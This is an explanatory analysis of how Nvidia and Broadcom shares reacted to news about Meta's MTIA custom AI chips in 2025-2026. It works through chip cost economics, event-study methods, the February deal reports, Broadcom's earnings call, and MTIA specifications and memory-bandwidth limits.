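# Investor reaction to Meta's MTIA chips in Nvidia and Broadcom shares

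## The companies, the chips and how a share price takes in news

On 11 March 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced four new generations of the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA), a family of AI chips that it develops with the chip company Broadcom and uses only in its own data centres. Investors in Nvidia, the dominant seller of AI chips, had to judge how many sales the company would lose because Meta, a large customer, had its own chips. For Broadcom, the question was how much more profit the programme would bring than investors already expected.

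### The chips and the work they do

Training is the computation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine its output. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question, draw an image or rank a list. A company trains a given model once or a few times but pays for inference on every request, so the inference bill grows with use.

Inference at Meta covers two different jobs. One is running generative AI models, which write text and make images. The other, much older at Meta, is running ranking and recommendation models, which need training as well as inference. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes these models as the neural networks that determine which posts and advertisements appear in users' feeds.

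A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a general-purpose processor with thousands of small cores that do arithmetic in parallel. Engineers first built GPUs for video games, but the same hardware suits neural networks, and Nvidia's GPUs are now the standard chips for both training and inference. A custom accelerator gives up some of that generality because its engineers design it for one customer's workloads. Broadcom calls these chips XPUs, as its chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts in December 2025 (CRN, *Broadcom Q4 2025 Earnings*).

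Memory is part of the technical case for specialised chips. A text model produces its answer piece by piece, and for each piece the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again, so its arithmetic units can sit idle until the data arrives. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked next to the processor, shortens the delay. Meta's engineers regard HBM bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read from this memory, as the most important factor in generative inference. *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (Meta, 2026) argues that chip companies typically build mainstream GPUs for the largest training runs, and that customers then use them for inference, often less cost-effectively.

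Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft are hyperscalers, companies that build and run the largest data centres. Their chip orders have become so big that buyers and sellers now state them in gigawatts of compute, which measure AI hardware by the electric power it draws. In April 2026, Meta (2026) announced a commitment to Broadcom of more than one gigawatt. The unit is useful for planning a power supply, but it doesn't specify the number of chips or their price. As a hypothetical example, one gigawatt would supply 500,000 accelerators if each drew two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, or a million if each drew one.

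Meta unveiled the first version of MTIA, an inference chip, in 2023. The second generation followed in April 2024 and, according to Meta's *Introducing Our Next Generation Infrastructure for AI* (2024), helped run the ranking and recommendation models behind advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta now calls the two chips MTIA 100 and MTIA 200. By March 2026 it had put hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips into production and had tested them with large language models such as its own Llama. At that point the programme had a substantial record only in inference for ranking and recommendation. It had achieved little yet in generative AI, for which Meta intended most of the new chips.

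### How Nvidia and Broadcom earn money

Nvidia designs products at its own expense and sells them finished to any buyer export rules allow. Data-centre customers mostly receive whole racks, or large parts of racks, with GPUs, central processors and networking equipment already matched to one another. Buyers include all the major cloud providers, as well as AI developers, other companies and public bodies. Software also gives customers a reason to stay, because leaving would mean replacing some of it as well as the chips. More than half of Nvidia's engineers work on software, and the company counts more than 7.5 million developers who use its CUDA programming platform and other tools.

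Nvidia had revenue of $215.9 billion in fiscal year 2026, which ended in January 2026, according to TheEnergyMag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Data centres accounted for $193.7 billion, or about 90%. The proportion was slightly higher in the quarter to 26 July 2026, when data centres brought in $89.0 billion of Nvidia's $96.2 billion revenue (Nvidia, 2026).

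In Broadcom's custom-chip business, the customer decides what the chip should compute and how. Broadcom adds circuit blocks it has already developed, including the high-speed links that carry data between chips, and turns the complete design into one a factory can make. It then has the processor and the HBM assembled into one package. Broadcom also sells the Ethernet switches that connect thousands of accelerators into one system, so it can earn revenue from both the chips and the network in a customer's new data centre. Nvidia counts Broadcom among its competitors in networking.

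AI makes up a smaller share of Broadcom's revenue than of Nvidia's. On its December 2025 earnings call, Broadcom reported revenue of $64 billion for the fiscal year that ended on 2 November 2025, including $20 billion from AI. Much of the rest came from other chips and business software, notably VMware. The AI figure includes switches and other networking parts as well as XPUs.

If a buyer cancels an order for GPUs, Nvidia can offer the same product to another customer, but Broadcom has no second buyer for a chip made to Meta's specification. Broadcom's *Form 10-K* for fiscal 2025, its annual report to the US securities regulator, warns that winning a design does not guarantee sales, that customers may delay or cancel plans or use their own products, and that Broadcom may be unable to resell what it has made. Broadcom's five largest end customers brought in about 40% of its revenue. News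 about a single customer's programme, good or bad, can therefore matter a good deal to Broadcom's shareholders.

Neither Nvidia nor Broadcom manufactures its own advanced AI processors, and both depend on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC produced about 95% of the wafers that Broadcom bought from outside manufacturers in fiscal 2025, while Nvidia uses both TSMC and Samsung. A hyperscaler that switches from GPUs to a Broadcom chip gets a different chip designer and pays a supplier with a different profit margin, but it probably still has to wait for the same factory capacity.

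### Why a buyer as large as Meta designs its own chip

Meta wants to diversify its sources of hardware, rely less on outside chipmakers and cut costs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Preparing to Deploy Four New Homegrown Chips to Handle AI* (2026). It also wants chips that suit its workloads. "Some of our workloads really are very customized to us," Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told a Morgan Stanley conference on 4 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Plans to Develop Custom Chips to Train Its AI Models* (2026). Li said Meta had started with ranking and recommendation.

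The cost argument for a custom chip depends on how many the company makes. Designing the chip and writing its software costs roughly the same for a thousand units as for a million. In return for that fixed cost, the company stops paying the margin that a supplier such as Nvidia adds to each unit. Nvidia (2026) reported a gross margin of 75.0% for the quarter that ended in January 2026, which means that products it sold for $100 cost it about $25 to make and deliver. The customer saves less than the remaining $75, because it must now fund engineering and software that Nvidia's margin partly paid for, and Broadcom charges a margin of its own.

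A short sum shows how the pieces fit. Let *F* be the fixed cost of the design, *p* the price of a GPU, *c* the cost of each custom chip including Broadcom's charge, and *w* the amount of useful work one custom chip does, as a fraction of what the GPU does. Replacing one GPU takes 1/*w* custom chips, so:

saving per GPU replaced = *p* − *c*/*w*

break-even number of GPUs replaced = *F* ÷ (*p* − *c*/*w*)

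Suppose, using invented numbers, that designing a custom chip costs $1 billion, each chip then costs $12,000, and it does 60% of the work of a $30,000 GPU. Replacing one GPU then takes $20,000 of custom hardware, which saves $10,000, so the project breaks even after replacing 100,000 GPUs. A company that needs 500,000 GPUs' worth of work saves $4 billion after paying for the design. A company that needs 20,000 saves $200 million on hardware but loses $800 million overall, which is why designing custom chips makes sense for hyperscalers and few other companies.

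The break-even point is sensitive to the assumptions, particularly *w*. If the custom chip does only 40% of a GPU's work, the saving is zero and no volume is large enough to break even. If Nvidia responds by cutting its price to $24,000, the break-even point rises from 100,000 GPUs to 250,000. A custom programme can therefore hurt Nvidia without taking any of its orders, because a buyer with a believable alternative can bargain for a lower price.

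Outsiders cannot calculate the formula's result for MTIA. In its March announcement, Meta (2026) called the chips "much more cost efficient" than general-purpose ones for their intended purposes, but it gave no unit costs. The fixed cost also recurs with every generation, and Meta intends to release a new chip about every six months. Its engineers expect to limit this cost by reusing parts of each design in the next. Meta also plans to keep buying from outside suppliers, so the formula applies to only some of its workloads.

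That demand is very large. In its results of 28 January 2026, Meta (2026) forecast capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and the hardware in them) of $115 billion to $135 billion for the year, up from $72.22 billion in 2025. By July, Meta (2026) had raised the range to $130 billion to $145 billion. Both ranges include buildings and other equipment as well as chips.

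Even so, a rough comparison shows why the same decision by Meta could affect the two shares differently. If Meta replaced $10 billion of GPU purchases in a year with custom chips, Nvidia would lose sales equal to about 5% of its fiscal 2026 data-centre revenue. At the invented costs above, the replacement chips would cost about $6.7 billion. If Broadcom billed all of that, the amount would equal a third of its fiscal 2025 AI revenue. Broadcom probably earns less on each dollar of such sales than Nvidia does, so the gap in profit would be narrower than the gap in revenue.

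### Surprises and abnormal returns

None of this is enough to work out how far either share should have moved on 11 March. A share price already reflects what investors expect a company to earn, so an announcement moves the price only to the extent that it changes those expectations. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, the standard survey of how economists measure such effects, applies this to company earnings, arguing that if announcements inform investors, their impact should depend on the "unexpected component". MacKinlay measured that component by comparing 600 quarterly announcements by 30 large American companies with analysts' forecasts. Profits had to beat the forecast by more than 2.5% to count as good news, however high they were.

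The same reasoning applies to a chip programme, except that nobody publishes a consensus forecast for one. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a successful MTIA programme is worth $10 to each Broadcom share and that investors think success is 80% likely. The share price then already includes $8 for the programme, so firm proof of success would add only $2, while cancellation would remove $8. A small rise on confirmation is therefore poor evidence that the programme is worth little to Broadcom.

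To isolate the effect of news, economists first remove the part of a share's movement that the wider market explains. What remains is the abnormal return, the share's actual return minus the return one would have expected without the event:

ARₜ = Rₜ − E(Rₜ | Xₜ)

Here Rₜ is the share's return on day *t*, and E(Rₜ | Xₜ) is its expected return given some background information Xₜ. In the most common version, the market model, that information is the return on a broad index such as the S&P 500, Rₘₜ, and the formula becomes:

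ARₜ = Rₜ − (α + βRₘₜ)

β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its average return apart from the market's movements. Researchers estimate both from a period before the event, such as the preceding 120 trading days, so the event cannot distort them.

Suppose a chip share has a β of 1.8 and an α of zero, and falls 2.5% on a day when the market falls 1%. The market's fall accounts for 1.8 percentage points of the drop, leaving an abnormal return of −0.7%. Subtracting the index's return from the share's would give −1.5%, about twice as large a loss. That shortcut assumes a β of one, and MacKinlay recommends it only when nothing better is possible.

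Researchers measuring the effect of an announcement usually include the day after it, in case the news came out after the market had closed. Bloomberg Law carried the Meta story at 2 p.m. UTC on 11 March, half an hour after trading opened in New York, so investors had most of the session to react before that day's close. Measuring over more days gives slower investors time to react, but it also picks up the effects of more unrelated news.

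Noise is the harder problem with only one announcement and two companies. MacKinlay could average over hundreds of announcements, so chance movements largely cancelled out. If a share's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2% on ordinary days (a plausible but invented figure), a move of 0.7% or more in either direction happens on about seven days in ten. Only a move of nearly 4% would pass the usual statistical test. Broadcom had about 4.74 billion shares in November 2025, so the $2-a-share surprise in the example above comes to about $9.5 billion. For a company worth $1 trillion, that is a move of about 1%, which is too small to distinguish from chance using a single day's price.

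## November 2025 to 5 March 2026: doubts about Meta's chips and Broadcom's reply

On 25 November 2025 Nvidia's shares fell after The Information, a technology news site, reported that Meta might spend billions of dollars on Google's AI chips. Google develops these custom chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), with Broadcom. Meta might rent TPUs in Google's data centres in 2026 and install them in its own from 2027, according to the account of the report in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia shares drop on report Meta may buy AI chips from Google* (2025). Google had already agreed to supply up to a million chips to the AI developer Anthropic, as Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia-Google AI Chip Rivalry Escalates on Report of Meta Talks* (2025) pointed out, so Meta would not have been its first big outside customer.

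Nvidia's shares fell as much as 7% during the day but closed down 2.6%, according to Oninvest's *Nvidia responded to the threat from Google that collapsed the stock*. Alphabet, Google's parent company, gained 1.6% and Broadcom 1.9%. Nvidia was worth about $4 trillion, so the 2.6% fall took roughly $100 billion off its value. Meta's order alone could hardly justify that. At a gross margin of 75%, losing $10 billion of sales a year would reduce Nvidia's gross profit by $7.5 billion a year, which would take about 13 years to add up to $100 billion. Part of the fall may have been chance, but investors who sold on the news were probably worried that other customers would follow Meta.

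They had some reason to worry. Roytburg (2025), in *Nvidia is so spooked by Google’s sudden AI comeback*, quotes Brian Kersmanc, a portfolio manager at GQG Partners who was already pessimistic about Nvidia. Kersmanc pointed out that Google had trained Gemini 3, its new and well-reviewed model, on TPUs without any GPUs.

Nvidia replied on X the same day. It wrote that it was "delighted by Google's success" and still supplied Google, but that it was "a generation ahead of the industry". It claimed that its GPUs had greater "performance, versatility, and fungibility" than ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits, or custom chips). Fungibility matters to data centre owners because a GPU that finishes one job can start a quite different one. Nvidia did not dispute that Meta was talking to Google.

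SiliconANGLE thought the news might mean that Meta was scaling MTIA back, or that it would keep MTIA for inference and use TPUs for training. Broadcom's shareholders had little to fear in either case, because Broadcom helps design both MTIA and TPUs. It would hurt them more if Meta moved from custom chips to GPUs, and two orders that Meta placed in February 2026 made that look possible.

### Three large deals in ten days

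Late on 17 February Meta and Nvidia announced a multi-year partnership covering millions of GPUs. Meta (2026) said the equipment would support training, inference and its "core business", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, mentioned Meta's personalisation and recommendation systems. MTIA already did some of this work, but Meta's announcement did not mention it.

Neither company gave a price. Analysts thought the deal was worth tens of billions of dollars, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta agrees to buy millions more AI chips from Nvidia* (2026). The finance site Parameter cites an HSBC estimate of about $3 million for a rack of Nvidia GPUs, with the new Rubin generation about 40% more expensive. At 72 GPUs to a rack, two million GPUs would cost between $83 billion and $117 billion, so the analysts' figure looks low, if anything. Meta would spread the cost over several years.

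Nvidia's shares rose 1.6% the next day. Broadcom's rose 0.3%, even though the deal also included Nvidia's Ethernet switches, which compete with Broadcom's. SiliconANGLE considered the deal bad news for MTIA because it suggested that Meta might not roll out a new training chip in 2026 as planned. The *Financial Times* had reported, citing anonymous sources, that Meta was having "technical challenges" with its new chips.

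On 24 February Meta agreed to buy six gigawatts of GPUs from Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), Nvidia's main rival in those chips. AMD is to start deliveries for the first gigawatt in the second half of 2026. Chapman (2026), in *Meta signs AI chips deal that could go up to $100 billion*, puts the deal's potential value at more than $100 billion. Reuters' *Meta signs multi-billion-dollar deal to rent Google AI chips, The Information reports* (2026) values the AMD deal at up to $60 billion.

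AMD also issued Meta a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. Meta earns the right to buy them in stages as its purchases grow to six gigawatts, and AMD attached further conditions. At AMD's price of about $200 a share at the end of February, the whole warrant would be worth about $32 billion. That amounts to a discount of a third to a half on the GPUs, depending on the estimate of the order's value, though AMD's share price could be very different by the time Meta receives the shares. The discount lowers the GPU price that a custom chip has to beat, so the deal weakened the financial case for MTIA as well as giving Meta a substitute for it.

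AMD's shares jumped more than 9% before the market opened. By the close Nvidia had gained 0.7% and Broadcom had lost 1.5%, which it more than recovered the next day.

Citing a person involved in the talks, The Information also reported on 26 February that Meta had signed a multi-year, multibillion-dollar contract to rent TPUs from Google. Meta and Google declined to comment to Reuters. SiliconANGLE's *Google and Meta reportedly strike new, multibillion-dollar AI chip deal* (2026) adds that Meta would use the TPUs to train and run its next large language models. According to The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-billion dollar deal to rent Google's TPUs*, Meta was also considering buying TPUs for its own data centres from 2027, and executives at Google's cloud business aimed to win up to 10% of Nvidia's annual revenue. Ten percent of Nvidia's fiscal 2026 revenue would be a little over $20 billion.

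### The Olympus report and the case against MTIA

At almost the same time, The Information reported that Meta had dropped its most advanced training chip. Molla's *Meta doubles down on custom inference chips after reportedly scrapping training chip* gives the chip's codename as Olympus. *Major obstacles encountered in Meta's self-developed chip project* (GMT8 Press, 2026) attributes the story to six people familiar with the matter. They said Meta had halted the project the week before because of design problems, told its AI infrastructure staff, and turned to a less complex version.

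The chip research firm SemiAnalysis later explained the cancellation more fully. Meta had bought the start-up Rivos partly for a processor design that programmers could use much as they use an Nvidia GPU, and planned to use that design in Olympus. Meta cancelled the chip because its packaging and the system around it were too ambitious and its software was far from ready. According to the technology site KOCPC, Meta had planned to finish designing Olympus in the last quarter of 2026 at the earliest, and volume production usually takes at least another nine months. On that schedule, the cancellation removed no revenue from anyone in 2026 and probably little in 2027.

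Many commentators were too certain that Broadcom would have earned that later revenue. The investment site MarketBeat regarded the loss of Olympus as bad for Broadcom, but only presumed that Broadcom was working on the chip.

Hock Tan would soon complain of "recent analyst reports" about MTIA without naming the analysts. Peddie's *Meta plays hybrid AI* describes a note by Jeff Pu of Haitong International Securities that may have been one of them. Before Meta signed with AMD, Pu predicted that Meta would buy AMD's MI455X chips as it scaled back its in-house plans, and said it had chosen them over TPUs. Pu was right that a big AMD order was coming, but wrong about TPUs if The Information's report of the Google contract was accurate.

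According to the summary in AllMind's *Meta's reported AI chip pullback seen bolstering Nvidia and AMD*, analysts at the investment firm Wedbush took the Olympus story as evidence of how costly and risky custom chips are, and thought it would help Nvidia and AMD. They were unsure about Broadcom, which might lose custom-chip work but sell more networking equipment for TPUs. The investment newsletter Epistrophy, looking ahead to Broadcom's results, wrote more bluntly of "Meta's big move away from custom Silicon and towards AMD".

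There was good evidence that Meta had halted Olympus, but much less that it was giving up on custom chips. Commentators inferred the second claim from Olympus and the size of Meta's GPU orders. Olympus was a training chip, while MTIA had proved itself in inference for ranking and recommendation, so Olympus's failure is weak evidence about MTIA. Meta also planned to spend up to $135 billion in a year, so large GPU orders didn't imply small MTIA orders. In early February, MarketBeat had read that spending plan as a sign that Meta would use MTIA more.

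Generative inference was a better reason to doubt Meta's chips. According to Peddie, Meta was already using an earlier AMD chip, the MI300X, for live AI features such as image editing and its assistant. Most of the upcoming MTIA chips were for the same kind of work, and six gigawatts of discounted AMD GPUs could do a lot of it.

Nvidia's and Broadcom's share prices reflect little of this argument. The table uses SiliconANGLE's figures for November and daily closing prices from the market-data service Stock Alarm for 2026. The changes are all raw, so they include the movement of the wider market.

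| Trading day | News | Nvidia | Broadcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2025 | Report that Meta may buy TPUs | −2.6% | +1.9% |
| 18 February 2026 | Meta's Nvidia deal, announced the evening before | +1.6% | +0.3% |
| 24 February 2026 | Meta's AMD deal | +0.7% | −1.5% |
| 26 February 2026 | Nvidia's results, published the evening before; report of Meta's TPU contract | −5.5% | −3.2% |
| 27 February 2026 | Accounts of the Olympus cancellation spread | −4.2% | −0.7% |

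Nvidia published its quarterly results on the evening of 25 February, so its steep fall the next day may have been a reaction to those results rather than to the TPU contract. Broadcom's fall on 26 February is also hard to attribute to the contract, because more TPUs should mean more revenue for Broadcom, and its shares had risen on similar news in November. The moves on 27 February are even harder to explain as a response to the Olympus news. Nvidia fell 4.2% even though it had just lost a potential competitor, while Broadcom, which the news was supposed to hurt, fell only 0.7%.

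Longer periods give no clearer answer, because the result depends on the start date. Between the close on 17 February and the close on 4 March, Broadcom fell 4.5% and Nvidia 1.0%, which might suggest that doubts about MTIA lowered Broadcom's share price. But from 25 February, just before the Olympus report, to the same end date, Broadcom fell 4.4% and Nvidia 6.4%. Some investors probably valued Broadcom lower because of Meta, but it isn't possible to tell from the share prices by how much.

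### Broadcom's results and what Tan said about Meta

Broadcom published its results after the market closed on 4 March. Quarterly revenue was $19.3 billion, up 29% from a year earlier, and AI revenue was $8.4 billion, up 106%. About two thirds of the AI revenue came from custom accelerators and the rest from networking, according to AlphaStreet's *Broadcom Inc Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

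Broadcom's revenue beat analysts' expectations by less than 1%, but its forecast of $22 billion for the next quarter was 7% above the $20.56 billion they expected, based on figures in SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom’s AI chip business jumps 106%* (2026). The forecast included $10.7 billion in AI revenue. Analysts had expected about $9.7 billion, according to Dolphin Research, an investment research firm.

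Tan told analysts that Broadcom had five customers for custom accelerators and was adding OpenAI as a sixth. Google was buying TPUs for its own use. Anthropic would take one gigawatt of TPUs in 2026 and more than three in 2027. OpenAI would deploy more than one gigawatt of its first custom chip in 2027. Tan did not name two other customers but said their shipments would more than double in 2027. He said Broadcom had "line of sight" to more than $100 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2027, including networking chips.

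Tan brought up Meta unprompted. He said the analysts were wrong and the MTIA roadmap was "alive and well". He said Broadcom was "shipping now" and, with the next generation, would "scale to multiple gigawatts in '27 and beyond".

The claim that Broadcom was shipping chips to Meta is stronger than the forecast. Tan could hardly be mistaken about the shipments, since he was Broadcom's chief executive and also sat on Meta's board. The forecast is much less precise and could mean two or more gigawatts in 2027 alone or a total reached over several years. The contract that Meta and Broadcom announced in April fits either reading, because it commits Meta to more than one gigawatt as the first phase of a multi-gigawatt rollout.

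Tan also said nothing specific about Olympus. When James Schneider of Goldman Sachs asked whether the custom chips other than TPUs would mostly do inference in 2027, Tan spoke about customers in general, saying that most begin with inference and that many of the chips now do training as well. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, was more direct at the Morgan Stanley conference the same day. According to MarketBeat, she was "hopeful" that Meta would "eventually" use custom chips to train AI models. The Information's account of the training chip and Tan's account of MTIA could therefore both be right.

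Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, tried to work out a total for 2027 from Tan's remarks. Rasgon counted three gigawatts for Anthropic, one for OpenAI, at least two for Meta and at least three for Google, or at least nine without the unnamed customers. At about $20 billion of Broadcom products per gigawatt, nine gigawatts would bring in $180 billion, far more than Tan's minimum of $100 billion. Tan replied that the total was close to 10 gigawatts and that revenue per gigawatt varied a lot between customers but was "not far" from Rasgon's figure.

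Tan did not confirm Rasgon's figure of two gigawatts for Meta. If it is right, Meta would bring Broadcom about $40 billion in 2027 at Rasgon's price per gigawatt. At the $10 billion per gigawatt implied by $100 billion over 10 gigawatts, it would bring in $20 billion. Even the lower figure equals all of Broadcom's AI revenue in fiscal 2025, so investors who trusted Tan stood to gain a lot from MTIA, and to lose a lot if Meta changed its plans.

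Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked how Broadcom could be so confident when its customers bought from several suppliers. Tan used MTIA as his example in reply. He said that for Meta and the other customers a custom chip was "strategic", whereas their purchases of GPUs and rented computing were "transactional". This distinction suits a seller of custom chips, but Meta's February deals do not fit it well, because Meta had agreed to work with Nvidia's engineers over several generations of chips and could end up owning about a tenth of AMD.

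Tan told attentive investors little new by naming Meta as a customer. MarketBeat had linked Meta's spending on MTIA to Broadcom's prospects a month earlier, and Epistrophy's worry about Broadcom's results makes sense only if its readers already knew of the relationship. The new information was Tan's denial that the programme was in trouble and the rough size and date he gave.

### Why the shares rose on 5 March

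Broadcom's shares closed at $332.77 on 5 March, up 4.8% from $317.53, adding roughly $72 billion to the company's value. Trading was heavier than on any other day between late January and mid-April.

The move was probably more than chance. Based on Stock Alarm's closing prices, Broadcom's daily change had a standard deviation of about 2.2% over the 30 trading days to 4 March, so a move of more than about 4.4% would pass the usual statistical test. Only one of those 30 days had a larger move. This check is rough because it leaves out the market's movement on the day, but Nvidia's shares rose only 0.2%, so a general rally in AI chip companies is unlikely to explain the move.

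A test of that kind can show that investors reacted to that evening's news, but not how much each piece of news contributed. The forecast for the next quarter's AI revenue was about 10% higher than analysts expected, which would normally be enough to lift a share without any mention of Meta. The $100 billion forecast for 2027 covered all six customers. Tan also said that Broadcom had secured scarce components, including high-bandwidth memory, through 2028, and the board authorised another $10 billion of share purchases.

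The call also eased worries about profit margins. Timothy Arcuri of UBS asked whether sales of complete racks, which earn less per dollar of revenue, would cut Broadcom's gross margin by about five percentage points. A five-point cut would reduce gross profit by $5 billion a year on annual revenue of $100 billion. Tan told Arcuri that "you must be a bit hallucinating". Kirsten Spears, the finance chief, then said that on further study the effect would not be substantial, which softened remarks Spears had made a quarter earlier.

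Minute-by-minute prices might help a little. Broadcom released its results before the call began, so a jump between the release and the call would not be a reaction to Tan's comments about Meta. Reactions during the call are still hard to separate, because Tan gave the MTIA update and the $100 billion forecast in the same opening speech. The two also overlap, since any chips Meta buys in 2027 are part of the $100 billion.

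The Meta remark could explain more of the rise if investors valued MTIA highly and had lost much of their faith in it. Suppose the February reports had cut investors' estimate of its chance of success from 80% to 50%, and Tan's denial restored it to 80%. If a successful programme were worth $10 a share, as in the earlier example, the remark would account for $3 of the $15.24 rise. If it were worth $50, the remark would account for $15, leaving almost nothing for the higher forecasts to explain, which is hard to believe.

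## 11 March 2026: what Meta announced and what the chips are for

A week after Hock Tan called the MTIA roadmap "alive and well", Meta published it. Five Meta engineers described the chips in a technical post, and the company explained its strategy in a newsroom post. Investors now had purposes, specifications and rough dates for the MTIA 300, 400, 450 and 500. They still had no prices or order volumes, so they could judge what kind of work the chips might take from Nvidia but not how much.

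The table takes the chips' purposes, dates and specifications from Meta's technical post. The Decoder's *Meta unveils four generations of custom AI chips to cut inference costs* reproduces the specifications in full. Bandwidth is in terabytes (trillions of bytes) per second. Compute is in petaflops, or quadrillions of arithmetic operations per second, and depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. The BF16 format uses 16 bits, FP8 and MX8 use eight, and MX4 uses four. Using fewer bits speeds up arithmetic and reading from memory but makes each number less precise. The last row gives the number of chips that share a fast local network and can work almost like one large processor.

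| | MTIA 300 | MTIA 400 | MTIA 450 | MTIA 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Training ranking and recommendation models | Generative AI, ranking and recommendation | Generative inference | Generative inference |
| Status in March 2026 | In production | Lab tests finished | Planned | Planned |
| Deployment | Under way | No date given | Early 2027 | 2027 |
| HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | 6.1 | 9.2 | 18.4 | 27.6 |
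| HBM capacity (GB) | 216 | 288 | 288 | 384–512 |
| MX4 compute (petaflops) | None | 12 | 21 | 30 |
| FP8/MX8 compute (petaflops) | 1.2 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| BF16 compute (petaflops) | 0.6 | 3 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Rated power (watts) | 800 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,700 |
| Chips in one group | 16 | 72 | 72 | 72 |

Only MTIA 300 was in use in March. Meta was "on the path to deploying" MTIA 400 but set no date. XPU.pub expected the chip later that year (*Meta Bares MTIA Roadmap, Accelerates NPU Development*, 2026). Cherney reported that Meta would introduce the three remaining chips "this year and in 2027" (*Meta unveils plans for batch of in-house AI chips*, 2026).

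Some coverage got the dates wrong. J2T's *Meta Platforms Just Unveiled Its New AI Chips*, a reprint of a Motley Fool article, dated MTIA 400 to early 2027, several months later than Meta planned to start competing with GPUs in generative AI. The Decoder put the chip too early, reporting that its rollout had begun, and Techzine wrote that several of the four chips were already in production.

### How much the chips improve

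Meta said MTIA 500 has 4.5 times the HBM bandwidth and 25 times the compute of MTIA 300. The bandwidth figure is right, since bandwidth grows by factors of 1.51, 2 and 1.5 from one chip to the next, which multiply to about 4.5.

The compute figure compares MTIA 500's 30 petaflops in the four-bit MX4 format with MTIA 300's 1.2 petaflops in the eight-bit MX8 format. Meta disclosed the difference in formats in a parenthesis, which The Decoder and Tom's Hardware's *Meta reveals four new MTIA chips built for AI inference* both left out. When both chips use eight-bit arithmetic, or both use 16-bit, the increase is 8.3 times. The larger figure is meaningful for a model that works well with four-bit numbers, because MTIA 300 cannot use MX4. Meta's engineers wrote that their custom formats preserve model quality, but they published no measurements.

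Rated power also more than doubles, from 800 to 1,700 watts, so eight-bit compute per watt rises 3.9 times and bandwidth per watt 2.1 times. These ratios matter more to a company that is short of electricity. One gigawatt could power at most about 830,000 MTIA 400 chips or 590,000 MTIA 500 chips, if none of it went to cooling, networking or other processors. An order of the same size in gigawatts would therefore give Broadcom fewer chips to sell with each new generation, though probably at a higher price each.

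Several reports also got the memory figures wrong. Between MTIA 400 and MTIA 450, the bandwidth doubles but the capacity, the amount of data the memory holds, stays at 288 GB. J2T reported that the capacity doubled and then rose by another 50%, which would put MTIA 500 at 864 GB and imply far larger purchases of a scarce component. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts internally developed AI chips for inference workloads* (2026) came closer with 516 GB, "twice as much" as MTIA 300. Meta's range is 384 to 512 GB, which is 1.8 to 2.4 times the capacity of MTIA 300.

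### Why memory bandwidth limits text generation

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To produce each one, the chip goes through the same steps:

1. It reads the model's weights (another name for most of its parameters) from HBM, a portion at a time, because its on-chip memory is too small to hold them all.
2. It combines the weights with numbers that represent the text so far, and calculates how likely each possible next token is.
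3. It picks a token, adds it to the text and reads the weights again for the next one.

The chip normally cannot start on a later token early, because that token depends on the one before it. Some models use only part of their weights for each token. Engineers call this design a mixture of experts, and the weights that a given token needs are its active weights. Reading them sets a ceiling on speed:

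maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A hypothetical model with 100 billion active weights, stored in MX4 at about half a byte each, would require the chip to read about 50 GB per token. MTIA 400 can read 9.2 TB per second, so it could produce at most 184 tokens per second for one user. MTIA 450 could produce at most 368.

Each weight needs roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 200 billion operations per token, which MTIA 400 can do in 17 microseconds. Reading the weights takes 5.4 milliseconds, over 300 times as long. Doubling the bandwidth would therefore double the speed for this user, while more compute would not help. Meta's changes between the two chips reflect this, as it doubled the bandwidth and raised eight-bit compute by only 17%.

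When the chip serves a hundred users at once, it can read each portion of the weights once and use it for all of their next tokens. Each user still gets up to 184 tokens per second, and the chip's total output is a hundred times higher. Output keeps growing with the number of users until the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights, at about 330 users on MTIA 400 and 290 on MTIA 450. Beyond that, compute limits output, and MTIA 450's advantage over MTIA 400 shrinks from 100% to 75%.

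Long conversations make bandwidth important again. The chip stores intermediate results for the text so far and reads them for every new token. Users generally cannot share these results the way they share the weights. If each conversation's results take up 1 GB, a chip with 100 users reads 150 GB per round of tokens instead of 50 GB.

| Invented case | MTIA 400: tokens per second per user (total) | MTIA 450: tokens per second per user (total) |
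|---|---|---|
| One user, short text | 184 (184) | 368 (368) |
| 100 users, short texts | 184 (18,400) | 368 (36,800) |
| 1,000 users, short texts | 60 (60,000) | 105 (105,000) |
| 100 users, 1 GB of stored results each | 61 (6,100) | 123 (12,300) |

With conversations of that size, compute never becomes the limit, however many users there are. On MTIA 400, each extra user adds about 109 microseconds of reading per round but only about 17 microseconds of arithmetic. Memory capacity also matters because it determines how many conversations fit on the chip. The model leaves 238 GB free, enough for 238 users. Mixtures of experts also need extra bandwidth when many users share a chip, since different users' tokens use different weights.

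Meta's claim that HBM bandwidth matters most in generative inference is thus well founded for long conversations and for services that need quick replies, but weaker for large batches of short requests. It doesn't apply to the first stage of a request, when the model processes the prompt. The chip has all the prompt's tokens from the start and can process many at once, so compute is usually the limit. Tom's Hardware rightly confines the point to decoding, the stage in which the model writes its answer.

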